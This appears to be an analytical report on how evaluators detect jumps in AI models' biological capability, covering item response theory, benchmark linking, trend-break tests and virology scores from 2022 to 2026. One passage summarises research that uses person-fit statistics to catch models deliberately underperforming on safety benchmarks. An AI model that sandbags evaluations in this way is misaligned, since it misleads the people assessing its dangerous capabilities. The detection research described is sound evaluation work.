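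For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This reported 5.3-fold reduction means the root mean squared error slightly more than halved, from about 1.2 to 0.5. The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous period's models, which assumes no progress. A forecast that continued the earlier trend would probably have been harder to beat, and it is the relevant comparison for detecting a step change.

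Scoring each transcript separately, measuring features such as length, and comparing numerical representations of the text all did worse, with errors between 0.86 and 1.01.

The method failed on an actual jump, the case that matters most to an evaluator. The first reasoning models with visible reasoning, which work through a problem at length before they answer, entered the study in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 placed their mathematical ability 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, which is more than the gap of about 1.5 units between the best mathematics models of late 2024 and early 2025. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges roughly halved the error for the reasoning models, but it was still far higher than for the other models.

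There is less evidence that pairwise judging works in science. Its error was 0.21, compared with 0.65 for the baseline, but the improvement was not significant in a test that allowed for the small number of reference models. When saturation was defined more strictly, as every model solving an item, pairwise judging did about 18% worse than the baseline, though the uncertainty was large. Science answers are often short, so a judge has little to compare.

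The science items were a mixture of GPQA questions, school-level science questions and vetted items from Humanity's Last Exam. They covered physics, chemistry, computer science and engineering as well as biology, and none came from a biosecurity test. The result may therefore not carry over to virology troubleshooting. The method worked much better in coding and cybersecurity, where transcripts record many steps, so ABC-Bench or ABLE might suit it better than a set of biology questions.

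Limited access to transcripts is another obstacle. Developers of closed models usually withhold the models' reasoning from outsiders, and in science, hiding it raised the prediction error from 0.27 to 0.94, worse than the baseline. The study's predictions for six closed models were good without the reasoning, but only in coding.

A judge can also mistake a fuller explanation for greater ability. In one physics example, the judge preferred the longer derivation and overlooked an error in it. If a developer trained its next model to explain every step, this kind of judge might report a gain in capability when only the style had changed.

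### Harder tests and the break in the series

Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing a harder test, as Laurent and colleagues did with LABBench2. Scores then have room to rise again, but they cannot be compared directly with scores on the old test. To link the two sets of scores, evaluators need results from several models on both tests.

In the following invented series, models A, B and C take both tests, and model D takes only the new one.

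| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% |
| B | 75% | 30% |
| C | 88% | 50% |
| D | Not tested | 70% |

For each of the first three models, the log-odds are about 2.0 lower on the new test than on the old one, which suggests that the new test is harder by a constant amount. Model D gained 0.85 in log-odds over C on the new test, and the two earlier gains were 0.89 and 0.85, so D's progress is ordinary. On the old test, D would have scored about 95%, only seven points above C. Without A's and B's scores on the new test, an evaluator would have seen a 20-point gain and had no trend to compare it with.

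The same models have to take both tests before the old one saturates. If A, B and C had all scored 98% on the old test, evaluators could not have used those results to connect the two scales. SecureBio's July 2026 release of the second version of the VCT was well timed, because the best full-test scores reported that spring on the first version were still below 60%.

A replacement test may also measure a different skill. Epoch AI describes the traditional reasoning test as text-only, short, easy to grade and within the ability of human experts, and recommends giving up at least one of these features. Adding images tests visual skill, longer tasks test persistence, and scores for outputs that are hard to grade depend on the graders. In each case, a model could improve on the new test for reasons that would not have affected its score on the old one, and converting between the scales cannot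 remove that ambiguity.

### When models know more than the people who write the key

Writing a harder test requires someone who knows the answers. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written on stepping down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe argues that experts will no longer be able to supply those answers once models outperform the best scientists. Human scores are already low on some tests, such as the WCB and ABC-Bench. Their answer keys may still be sound, because a specialist in a narrow field can write a good question that other specialists can't answer, but few people could check them.

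Errors in a test's answer key can make a better model score lower than a worse one. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions written by experts, the official answer is right on 80. One model has learned to answer exactly as the experts do, including their mistakes, so it scores 100% although its true accuracy is 80%. Its successor correctly answers all 80 sound questions and 15 of the other 20, for a true accuracy of 95%. The key marks those 15 answers wrong, so the successor scores at most 85%. The measured score falls by at least 15 points even though true accuracy rises by 15.

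Asking more experts helps only if their mistakes differ. Donoughe says close study has shown that scientists overestimate their own abilities and how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics. If so, an answer key based on the consensus of a few specialists is weaker than it looks. Expert baselines are also limited, because once two models outperform every available expert, the share of experts beaten is 100% for both.

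Donoughe prefers tasks that experts can't do but can still check, such as predicting the result of a new experiment, where they can compare the prediction with the actual result. Anthropic's test on Dyno Therapeutics' unpublished sequences worked this way. Optimisation tasks also avoid a fixed ceiling, because a design better than the best human one can still score higher.

Noise in experimental results also limits how high a model can score. If repeated measurements of the same samples correlate at 0.8, even a model that predicted the true values exactly would have an expected correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with one set of measurements. Evaluators therefore need to measure the noise before they conclude that models have stopped improving.

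Donoughe also accepts that experiments can't easily grade a new idea, a theory or a choice of research direction, because its value may not be clear for years. Biosecurity has a more immediate limit, because checking a model's answer on the most dangerous tasks would mean doing the dangerous experiment. Evaluators therefore have to use harmless substitutes and judge how well success on them carries over to the real tasks.

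## Can item-level statistics show what a new model can do that older ones could not?

Suppose a new model scores 64% on a virology test and its predecessor scored 60%. The new model may have answered a few more questions of every kind correctly, or it may have solved a group of design problems that every earlier model had failed. Item-level results can distinguish these cases and the total score cannot, but an evaluator also needs to know how an ordinary gain would be spread across the questions, which item response theory predicts.

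### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory comes from educational testing. According to *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021), Lord (1952) and Rasch (1960) developed it from earlier attempts to measure traits that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applied it to programs that play video games.

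In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the item. The discrimination $a$ measures how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. A model one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance if $a$ is 0.5 and a 95% chance if $a$ is 3. The log-odds formula for a test of equally hard items is the special case in which $a$ is 1 and every item has the same $b$.

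To fit the formula, an evaluator starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each item, with correct answers marked 1 and wrong answers 0. Software then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make this table most probable. An item that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. An item that weak models solve almost as often as strong ones gets a low discrimination, which can be a sign of a faulty answer key. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that many low-discrimination items had wrong labels.

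Once the evaluator knows the item parameters, the best estimate of a new model's ability is the value of $\theta$ at which

$$\sum_j a_j u_j = \sum_j a_j P_j(\theta)$$

where $u_j$ is 1 if the model answered item $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. In words, the expected score, with each item weighted by its discrimination, must equal the actual one. If all items have the same discrimination, two models that answer the same number of them correctly get the same ability, whichever items they solved. The ability estimate alone therefore cannot reveal a new kind of success. For that, an evaluator has to look at how the answers depart from the formula.

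### Why hard items can gain most without a new skill

Suppose a test has three items, each with a discrimination of 1.5, and their difficulties are −2, 0 and 2. The old model has an ability of 1, and the new one has an ability of 2.

| Item difficulty | Old model's chance | New model's chance | Gain in points | Information about the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 1 | 0.006 |
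| 0 | 81.8% | 95.3% | 14 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 50.0% | 32 | 0.56 |

The new model has improved by one unit of general ability and in no other way. It gains about 1 point on the easy item, 14 on the middle one and 32 on the hard one. Someone who saw only the gains might conclude that it had learned to do something specific to hard problems, but a single overall improvement produces the whole pattern. (An item far beyond both models would also hardly change. At a difficulty of 5, the gain is less than one point.)

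The last column gives each item's information, $a^2P(1-P)$, which measures how much an answer improves the estimate of a model's ability. It peaks at $a^2/4$, when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information. For the new model, 100 items like the hard one would give a standard error of about 0.13, while 100 like the easy one would give about 1.3, which is more than the difference in ability between the two models.

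Hofmann and colleagues used this quantity to choose each item according to how well a model had done so far, as computerised exams do for people. In tests on models that were still in training, their method gave more valid and less variable results on MMLU than random selection did with fifty times as many items. A pathogen test with only 100 items offers far fewer to choose from, but the method still gives evaluators a reason to write new items whose difficulty is near the ability of the best models.

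The same arithmetic matters when reading RAND's August 2026 generational study of dual-use biology benchmarks. Ellison and colleagues used item response theory and a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a frontier of tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

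One would expect both findings if general ability had simply kept rising, because easy tasks would stop providing information and the largest gains would move to harder ones. The concentration of gains on harder tasks is therefore weak evidence that models have acquired a new skill. It still matters for safeguards if those tasks are as relevant to real risks as the theory suggests.

### Gains that general ability does not explain

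If a new model's score on a group of items rises more than its general ability predicts, that is evidence of a new skill. Suppose a test includes ten protein-design tasks, all with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. The old model, at an ability of 1, should solve about two of them, and it does. The new model's answers to the rest of the test give it an ability of 2, so it should solve about five. If it solves five, its design score has more than doubled, but its higher general ability explains the increase. If it solves nine, it has done much better than expected, because a model with a 50% chance on each task would solve nine or more only about 1% of the time.

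This calculation assumes the ability estimate is exact. If the new model's true ability were 2.3, it would have a 61% chance on each design task and would solve at least nine about 5% of the time. The evaluator also has to leave the design tasks out of the ability estimate, because success on them would raise the predicted score they are compared with. As with decisive tests, the evaluator should choose the group of tasks before seeing any results.

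The old model needs the same check. If it had also solved far more design tasks than its ability predicted, the new model's specialism in design would not be new. If it had solved far fewer, it might have been refusing or deliberately underperforming on those tasks.

Psychometricians call such comparisons person-fit statistics. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used them to look for deliberate underperformance among 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs, the statistics caught 90% of runs in which a model held back only on certain categories of question. They worked much less well when a model held back equally on all questions, because it then looked like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing 40 answers with the model's earlier record caught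 84% of those cases.

The researchers used prompts to produce the underperformance, which probably makes it easier to detect than underperformance learned in training. An evaluator who finds an apparent new skill in pathogen work should still run this check on the previous model. Leaked answers, a loosened filter or a new software tool can also raise scores on one group of items more than on the rest. Item-level statistics can show where an unexpected gain occurred, but finding its cause requires the controls on test conditions.

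The method has the least evidence about tasks that no earlier model could do. Suppose that five older models, with abilities spaced evenly from 0 to 1, all fail an item with a discrimination of 1.5. This would happen about 57% of the time if the item's difficulty were 2 and about 97% of the time if it were 4, so the failures barely distinguish the two. But a new model with an ability of 2 would have a 50% chance of solving the item if its difficulty were 2 and only a 5% chance if it were 4. The old results therefore cannot show whether the new model's success is routine or remarkable.

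Real tests contain many such items. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) found that all 29 models in their main analysis failed 85 of the 513 questions drawn from Humanity's Last Exam. They removed these questions before fitting the formula, since a question that every model fails provides no information about the differences between models. But an evaluator looking for new abilities would want to try those questions first on the next generation of models. A success on one of them is worth investigating, though the evaluator would need similar tasks of known difficulty to judge how surprising it was.

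### Linking tests through common items or common models

Evaluators can also use these statistics to compare models that took different tests. One way is to keep some items when they replace a test. Suppose that a new version retains 20 questions from the old one. On the old scale, these have an average difficulty of 0.5. When evaluators fit the new version separately, the same questions come out at −0.7. The questions have not changed, so the evaluators add 1.2 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. (If the difficulties are also more or less spread out than before, they have to stretch or compress the scale as well.)

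Leaked answers can distort this link. If the newer models have seen the retained questions, those questions will look easier than they are, with an average difficulty of, say, −1.2 instead of −0.7. The evaluators would then add 1.7 instead of 1.2 and place every newer model half a unit too high. If only a few questions have leaked, the evaluators should be able to identify them, because their difficulties will have fallen more than those of the other retained questions. This check fails if all the retained questions have leaked, because no unaffected ones remain for comparison.

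The other way to link two tests is to give both to the same models, which works even when the tests share no questions. The conversion between an old and a new test through their log-odds is one example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach in the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most of the team worked at Epoch AI and the rest at Google DeepMind, which also funded the research.

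Their formula has the same shape as the one for items, with a whole benchmark in place of each item:

$$\text{score}_{mk} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_k(C_m - D_k))}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_k$ is the difficulty of benchmark $k$, and $\alpha_k$ controls how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. If two benchmarks both have $\alpha_k = 2$, with difficulties of 1 and 2, a model that scores 73% on the easier one has a capability of 1.5, and a model that scores 50% on the harder one has a capability of 2. The second model is therefore half a unit more capable, although the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

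Nobody knows beforehand how difficult the benchmarks are, so the method estimates their difficulty together with the models' capabilities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they score well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models score badly on them. Chess ratings work similarly, because each player's rating depends on the ratings of their opponents. Both methods work as long as enough results connect the players, or in this case the models and benchmarks. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores.

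The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that ECI values are meaningful only for comparing models.

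None of the 38 benchmarks in the original study is specifically a biology test, although general tests such as GPQA include some biology. Extra training in virology could therefore make a model much better at virology without raising its ECI score much. The Bio Capabilities Index on SecureBio's dashboard applies the ECI's methodology to biology evaluations. SecureBio tests every model in the same set-up, so its results are easier to compare across models than those of Ho and colleagues, who took many scores from outside sources that had used different software. However, SecureBio's index uses far fewer tests.

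Both indices use average scores on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used averages because item-level results were unavailable for many of the benchmarks they wanted to include. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would therefore roughly double its influence, even though the models' answers were the same. If the index counts the VCT, MBCT and HPCT as separate benchmarks, a new model that has only become better at their shared multiple-response format will receive credit three times.

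An index can show a gain above the trend, but it cannot identify which tasks a model has newly learned to do. Comparing predicted and actual scores on each benchmark helps narrow them down. If a new model's index predicts 50% on a protein-design test and the model scores 70%, the test's individual items are worth examining.

### Objections to these methods

Item response theory was designed for exams with thousands of candidates, but biology evaluators may have only a few dozen models. If 27 models took the VCT, each item's difficulty and discrimination would have to be estimated from 27 answers. Even with discrimination fixed at 1, the standard error of an item's difficulty would be about 0.4 if each model had an even chance of solving it, and about 0.9 if each had a 5% chance. The estimates would therefore be least certain for items that few models can solve, which matter most for detecting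 a new capability.

Sharma and colleagues had this problem with their 29 models. Between 14% and 26% of items had an estimated discrimination above 5, depending on the random starting values. At a discrimination of 5, the chance of success rises from 8% to 92% within a single unit of ability, which is implausibly sharp for most questions. They capped the estimates at 5. The estimated difficulties also shifted with the starting values, although the top-ranked models stayed the same. These shifts matter little for ranking models, but they make it harder to predict how a model should do on ten particular questions.

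Many of the models are also related. Successive generations from one developer may share training data and methods, and smaller versions often learn from larger ones. Thirty models from four developers therefore provide less evidence about an item than 30 unrelated models would. Evaluators cannot make related models independent, but they can partly compensate. They can give all items the same discrimination, which halves the number of item parameters, or use a prior that pulls extreme estimates towards the average, as Hofmann and colleagues did. They can also test groups of similar items instead of single ones, so that errors in individual difficulties partly cancel out.

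A second objection is that biology involves more than one skill. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that a single metric for all of biology is likely to miss areas where a model is particularly capable, because a model may become highly proficient in a narrow area before it is generally capable. For example, if an index weighted 12 tests equally, a 24-point gain on one test and none on the others would raise the index by two points, the same as a two-point gain on every test.

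Among existing models, however, one general ability accounts for much of the variation. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the subject categories in Humanity's Last Exam, which include biology and medicine, measure separate abilities. The categories explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulated data with only one underlying ability. The difference was not significant, as that would have required a result above 4.2%. Simulations showed that the study would have detected clearly distinct abilities but could have missed small ones.

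*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, found a similar result for hazardous knowledge by estimating several abilities at once. It analysed answers from 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions. Scores on WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. The correlation is negative because this version of the test gives higher scores to models that lack the knowledge. An evaluator who saw a typical rise in hazardous knowledge on WMDP could therefore explain most of it by better general reasoning, without any advance specific to biology.

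These results come from broadly trained models and may not hold for a future model trained heavily in one area of biology. Ai2's models also all date from March 2025 or earlier, and the abilities such an analysis finds depend on which benchmarks it includes. Still, because general ability dominated among past models, a model with an isolated strength in virology should stand out from the pattern. An evaluator would notice it only by examining departures from the pattern as well as the index itself.

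A third objection is that some items are harder for one family of models than for another. The two-parameter formula assumes that a model with higher ability has a higher chance of success on every item. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions and showed that this assumption can fail badly. Two variants of the same small model differed by only 17 correct answers overall. Yet on one set of multiple-choice questions, the first did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C.

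Luo and colleagues extended the formula with a map on which each model and item has a position. The further a model is from an item, the lower its chance of success:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + \beta - d$$

Here $\beta$ is the item's easiness and $d$ is the distance between the two. Items with the same correct answer often lay close together on the map. The grouping was stronger when evaluators scored the option letters than when they scored the option text, so part of what looked like a difference in skill came from the answer format. A new generation of models without the earlier bias toward option A could score higher on a cluster of biology questions without any gain in biological knowledge. Varying the order of the options would reveal this.

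Models from the same developer also tend to share real strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark. At identifying places from images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models scored higher. Comparing a new model with its predecessor from the same developer removes much of this effect. If a developer's models have always scored 10 points above prediction on image questions, it would be surprising for the next one to score 25 points above, but not 10. The comparison is less useful for a developer's first model or after a major change in training.

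The last objection is that every result added to an index affects the fit, so an old model's estimated capability can change even though nobody has retested it. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially unstable. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet. When better models arrive, the estimated difficulty can fall, which can also change the capability estimates of models that took the benchmark earlier.

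Published margins of error leave out some of this movement. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the two models that anchor the ECI are defined to have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval is relative to them. Those intervals are often wide compared with the gap between models with neighbouring scores. For example, Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, each with a margin of about three points.

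The overall trend is more robust than the individual values. When Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, randomly leaving out some of the benchmarks, 95% of the fits put the pace of progress between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. Changes of pace were harder to detect. In simulations, their method usually recognised a doubling of the pace within two or three months at moderate noise levels, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulated histories that contained none. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Their example simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks, considerably more than a biology index can draw on, so any acceleration flagged by such an index would need at least as much checking.

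When comparing two generations, an evaluator can avoid much of this instability by estimating item difficulties from older models only and recording the predictions before testing the new model. Including the new model's answers in the fit would lower the estimated difficulty of the items it solved and make its successes look less surprising. The evaluator can update the difficulties for the next comparison, but should keep the earlier version so that others can check whether an apparent jump came from the new model's answers or from the update.

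## Is biological capability rising steadily or in steps?

The public data are not enough to determine whether biological capability is rising steadily or in steps. Scores on biology tests have risen a great deal since 2022, but the published series are short and combine results from different testers, so a steady rise with ordinary scatter can easily look like a step.

### Predicting the next release

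To check for a step, an evaluator fits a trend line to earlier releases, extends it to the new model's release date, and compares the model's distance from the line with the usual scatter around it. Suppose an index has been rising by 14.5 points a year. A model released three months after its predecessor should then gain about 3.6 points. If the predecessor lay on the line and the new model gains 6 points, the surprise is 2.4 points. With a scatter of 1.5 points, that is only

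$$\frac{6 - 3.6}{1.5} \approx 1.6$$

standard deviations. A steady trend would produce a surprise at least this large about 6% of the time, so a developer that releases eight models a year has a better than one-in-three chance of at least one.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the line is itself an estimate. With eight earlier releases at three-month intervals, the standard error of the prediction is

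$$1.5 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{4.5^2}{42}} \approx 1.9$$

The 1 under the root is the new model's scatter, the 1/8 is the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term is the uncertainty in its slope. This last term grows as the line is extended further beyond the data. With so few releases, the 5% cutoff also rises from 1.96 to 2.45 standard errors. The new model would therefore have to gain more than about 8.3 points, over twice the expected amount, for an evaluator to call the result significant.

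A model's distance from the line is a better measure of a jump than its gain over its predecessor. If the predecessor had been 1.5 points below the line, a model that gained 6 points would be only 0.9 points above it. The gain would look surprising mostly because the predecessor scored below the line.

Uneven release dates cause similar confusion. On the same trend, a model released nine months after its predecessor should gain about 11 points, which would look like a jump on a chart that spaced releases evenly. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a much shorter interval in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, with a release roughly every six weeks. The expected gain over six weeks is about 1.7 points, barely more than the scatter, so the pace is hard to judge from a single release.

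Many charts also show only the best score so far. Such a line is flat until a model sets a record and then rises vertically, so it looks like a staircase even when the underlying trend is smooth. Luck also inflates the record. If the scores of equally capable models have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five will be about 1.7 points above their true level on average, and the best of 20 about 2.8 points above. The record can therefore rise because more models are tested, without any gain in capability. Following one developer's main models, or fitting a trend to all the leading models, avoids most of these problems.

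### Testing for a break in the trend

An evaluator with a longer series can ask whether two lines, one before a given date and one after it, fit much better than a single line. Economists call this a Chow test. If $R_1$ is the sum of squared errors around one line, $R_2$ is the sum around two, and $n$ is the number of releases, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(R_1 - R_2)/2}{R_2/(n-4)}$$

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the formula adjusts for the second line's extra slope and intercept. Suppose the squared errors for 12 releases add up to 40 around one line and 20 around two. $F$ is then 4, below the 4.46 needed for significance at the 5% level, even though the second line halves the total squared error.

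That cutoff applies only if the evaluator chose the date beforehand. Someone who tries every date and reports the best one needs a higher cutoff, nearly 6 even in long series, because some date will usually look like a break by chance.

Evaluators need results from later models to know how to interpret a break in the trend. If capability rose in a single step, later models stay above the old trend line by about the same amount. If progress accelerated, the gap keeps growing. If the surprising model was a fluke, its successors fall back towards the line. Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases on the day the surprising model is released, when a decision about safeguards may be due.

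### Steps that come from the scoring rule

A strict scoring rule can make steady progress look like a step. Suppose an item counts as correct only when five independent judgements are all right. If accuracy on each judgement rises from 70% to 85%, the score rises from $0.70^5 \approx 17\%$ to $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$. The table shows a model that improves by the same ten points each generation.

| Accuracy on each judgement | Score when all five must be right | Gain in score |
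|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | – |
| 60% | 8% | 5 points |
| 70% | 17% | 9 points |
| 80% | 33% | 16 points |
| 90% | 59% | 26 points |

A line fitted to the first three scores would show a break at the fourth. The VCT uses this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, so an apparent acceleration on it needs to be checked against accuracy on individual statements.

Cutoffs can produce an even sharper step. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, language models graded AI-written laboratory protocols from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant the protocol lacked an essential component and was not feasible. Suppose each model's scores vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average rises from 4.5 for one model to 5.5 for the next, the share of feasible protocols rises from 16% to 84%. AISI dates the first feasible protocols to late 2024, but gradual improvement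 would also have produced a first one at some point.

The same applies to the dates on which models overtook experts. In AISI's tests, models first overtook experts on open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024, on written troubleshooting questions in mid-2024, and on troubleshooting with images in mid-2025. These dates show when rising scores passed a fixed expert baseline, but not how fast the scores were rising.

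### The dispute over sudden emergence

Researchers have argued about this question since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then climbed steeply. If dangerous biological abilities developed this way, tests on smaller models would give little warning of them.

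Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters of the answer were wrong, instead of requiring an exact match, the sudden rise became smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by scoring them more strictly.

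Wei replied in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that people often want an exact match, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. This is a strong argument in biology, where one essential mistake can ruin an experiment. The point at which whole procedures start to work is just as important when partial credit rises smoothly. It is easier to anticipate, though, because an evaluator who tracks the separate judgements can see the score approaching the steep part of the curve.

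Later work suggests that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict partly because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one.

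Researchers have also made some progress in predicting when abilities will emerge. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues trained weaker models directly on a task and found that the ability emerged in less capable models than it otherwise would have. In some cases, they could use the results to predict when the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

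These studies mostly compare models built in similar ways at different sizes. Successive commercial releases also differ in training methods, data and tools, so capability could jump between releases even if it rose smoothly with size. The scoring rule is therefore only one possible explanation for a jump. A jump that still appears under a different scoring rule may be real, and a new training method is an obvious possible cause.

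### Virology scores from 2022 to 2026

The best historical evidence comes from Justen's tests of 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the top score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold, with OpenAI's o3 scoring twice as high as expert virologists by the end. Several models also matched or exceeded experts on the biology parts of GPQA and WMDP and on a set of cloning problems from LAB-Bench.

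A fourfold rise over 29 months could be a step, or it could be steady growth with the score doubling about every 14 months. The strict scoring rule also magnifies the rise, because with six statements per question and independent errors, raising accuracy per statement from 69% to 87% is enough to quadruple the score. Scores levelled off well below 100% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical abstracts, and on the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP. Justen suspected saturation and errors in the questions. The apparent pace of progress therefore depended heavily on the test.

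Later scores come from several sources. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, lists ten VCT results by release date on its page *Biological weapons development*. The page cites an April 2025 paper for all ten, but four of the models came out after that paper, so their scores probably come from the developers. The table combines the records from that list with SecureBio's result for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint and its approximate score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

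| Model | Release | VCT score | Pace since the previous record (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19% | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 (checkpoint) | April 2026 | 52% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 54% | 11 |

The last figure in the table rests on a two-point gain over about two months, which is well within the noise. The overall slowdown is harder to dismiss as noise, with scores rising by about 27 points a year up to o3 and by about 8 points a year afterwards. Extending a line fitted to the first three models gives about 60% for November 2025, when the best listed model scored 48%. The slowdown also appears in log-odds, so it isn't just the usual flattening near 100%. The strict scoring rule can't explain it either, because it makes equal improvements look larger as scores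 rise.

Part of the early rise may have come from training models to reason at length before answering. o1 had this training and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4.5, which came out after o1 but also lacked it, scored 28%, seven points below o1 and nine above GPT-4o. This explanation is consistent with Justen's finding that the extended reasoning features of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually raised scores, while asking a model to think step by step made little difference. Reasoning training is the most plausible candidate for a real step in the virology record, though the evidence comes from only a handful of models.

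The slowdown in the table is smaller if Anthropic's own test is counted. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in that test in April 2026. Including this score raises the pace since o3 from about 8 points a year to about 14, which is still only half the earlier rate. Differences between test versions add uncertainty. Reed and colleagues point out that the developers' reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early version of the VCT with slightly different questions.

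Mythos Preview also tests the forecasting method on real data. A line fitted to the scores of five earlier Anthropic models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, rises by about 19 percentage points a year and predicts a score of about 53% for early April 2026. Mythos Preview scored between four and five points higher. Because the line is based on only five models, whose scores are quite scattered, the standard error of the prediction is almost four points, so Mythos Preview was only about 1.2 standard errors above it. The nine-point gain over Opus 4.6 looked more dramatic because Opus 4.6 had barely improved on Opus 4.5.

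### What other biology tests show

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 68% on World Class Biology, the test of rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio, which measured the score, reports that it is about nine points above GPT-5.5's, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. The April checkpoint of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, and SecureBio doesn't explain the difference. The gain is therefore about 15 points over the April checkpoint, nine over the later GPT-5.5 figure, or five over GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 63.2% on the questions it answered.

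With 96 questions, a nine-point gain is about two standard errors if the two models disagree on a fifth of them. The gain is less certain than that because questions share scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only about two points over the checkpoint on the VCT and four on the molecular biology test, and a general step in biological ability should have raised those scores more. An improvement in rare knowledge or luck on one small test would fit the results better.

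Combining such results in an index should reduce the influence of any one test. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Bio Capabilities Index has risen clearly across generations, although some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions. If a later model refuses less, its score can jump without any gain in capability. SecureBio reports no test for a break in this trend, and the overall rise could be steady or made up of several steps.

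AISI has the longest government record, covering models released from 2022 to October 2025. Experts scored 38% on its set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022 and about 60% above them in 2025, a rise from roughly 23% to 61%. They gained about 15 points to match the experts at the beginning of 2024, then about 23 more by 2025.

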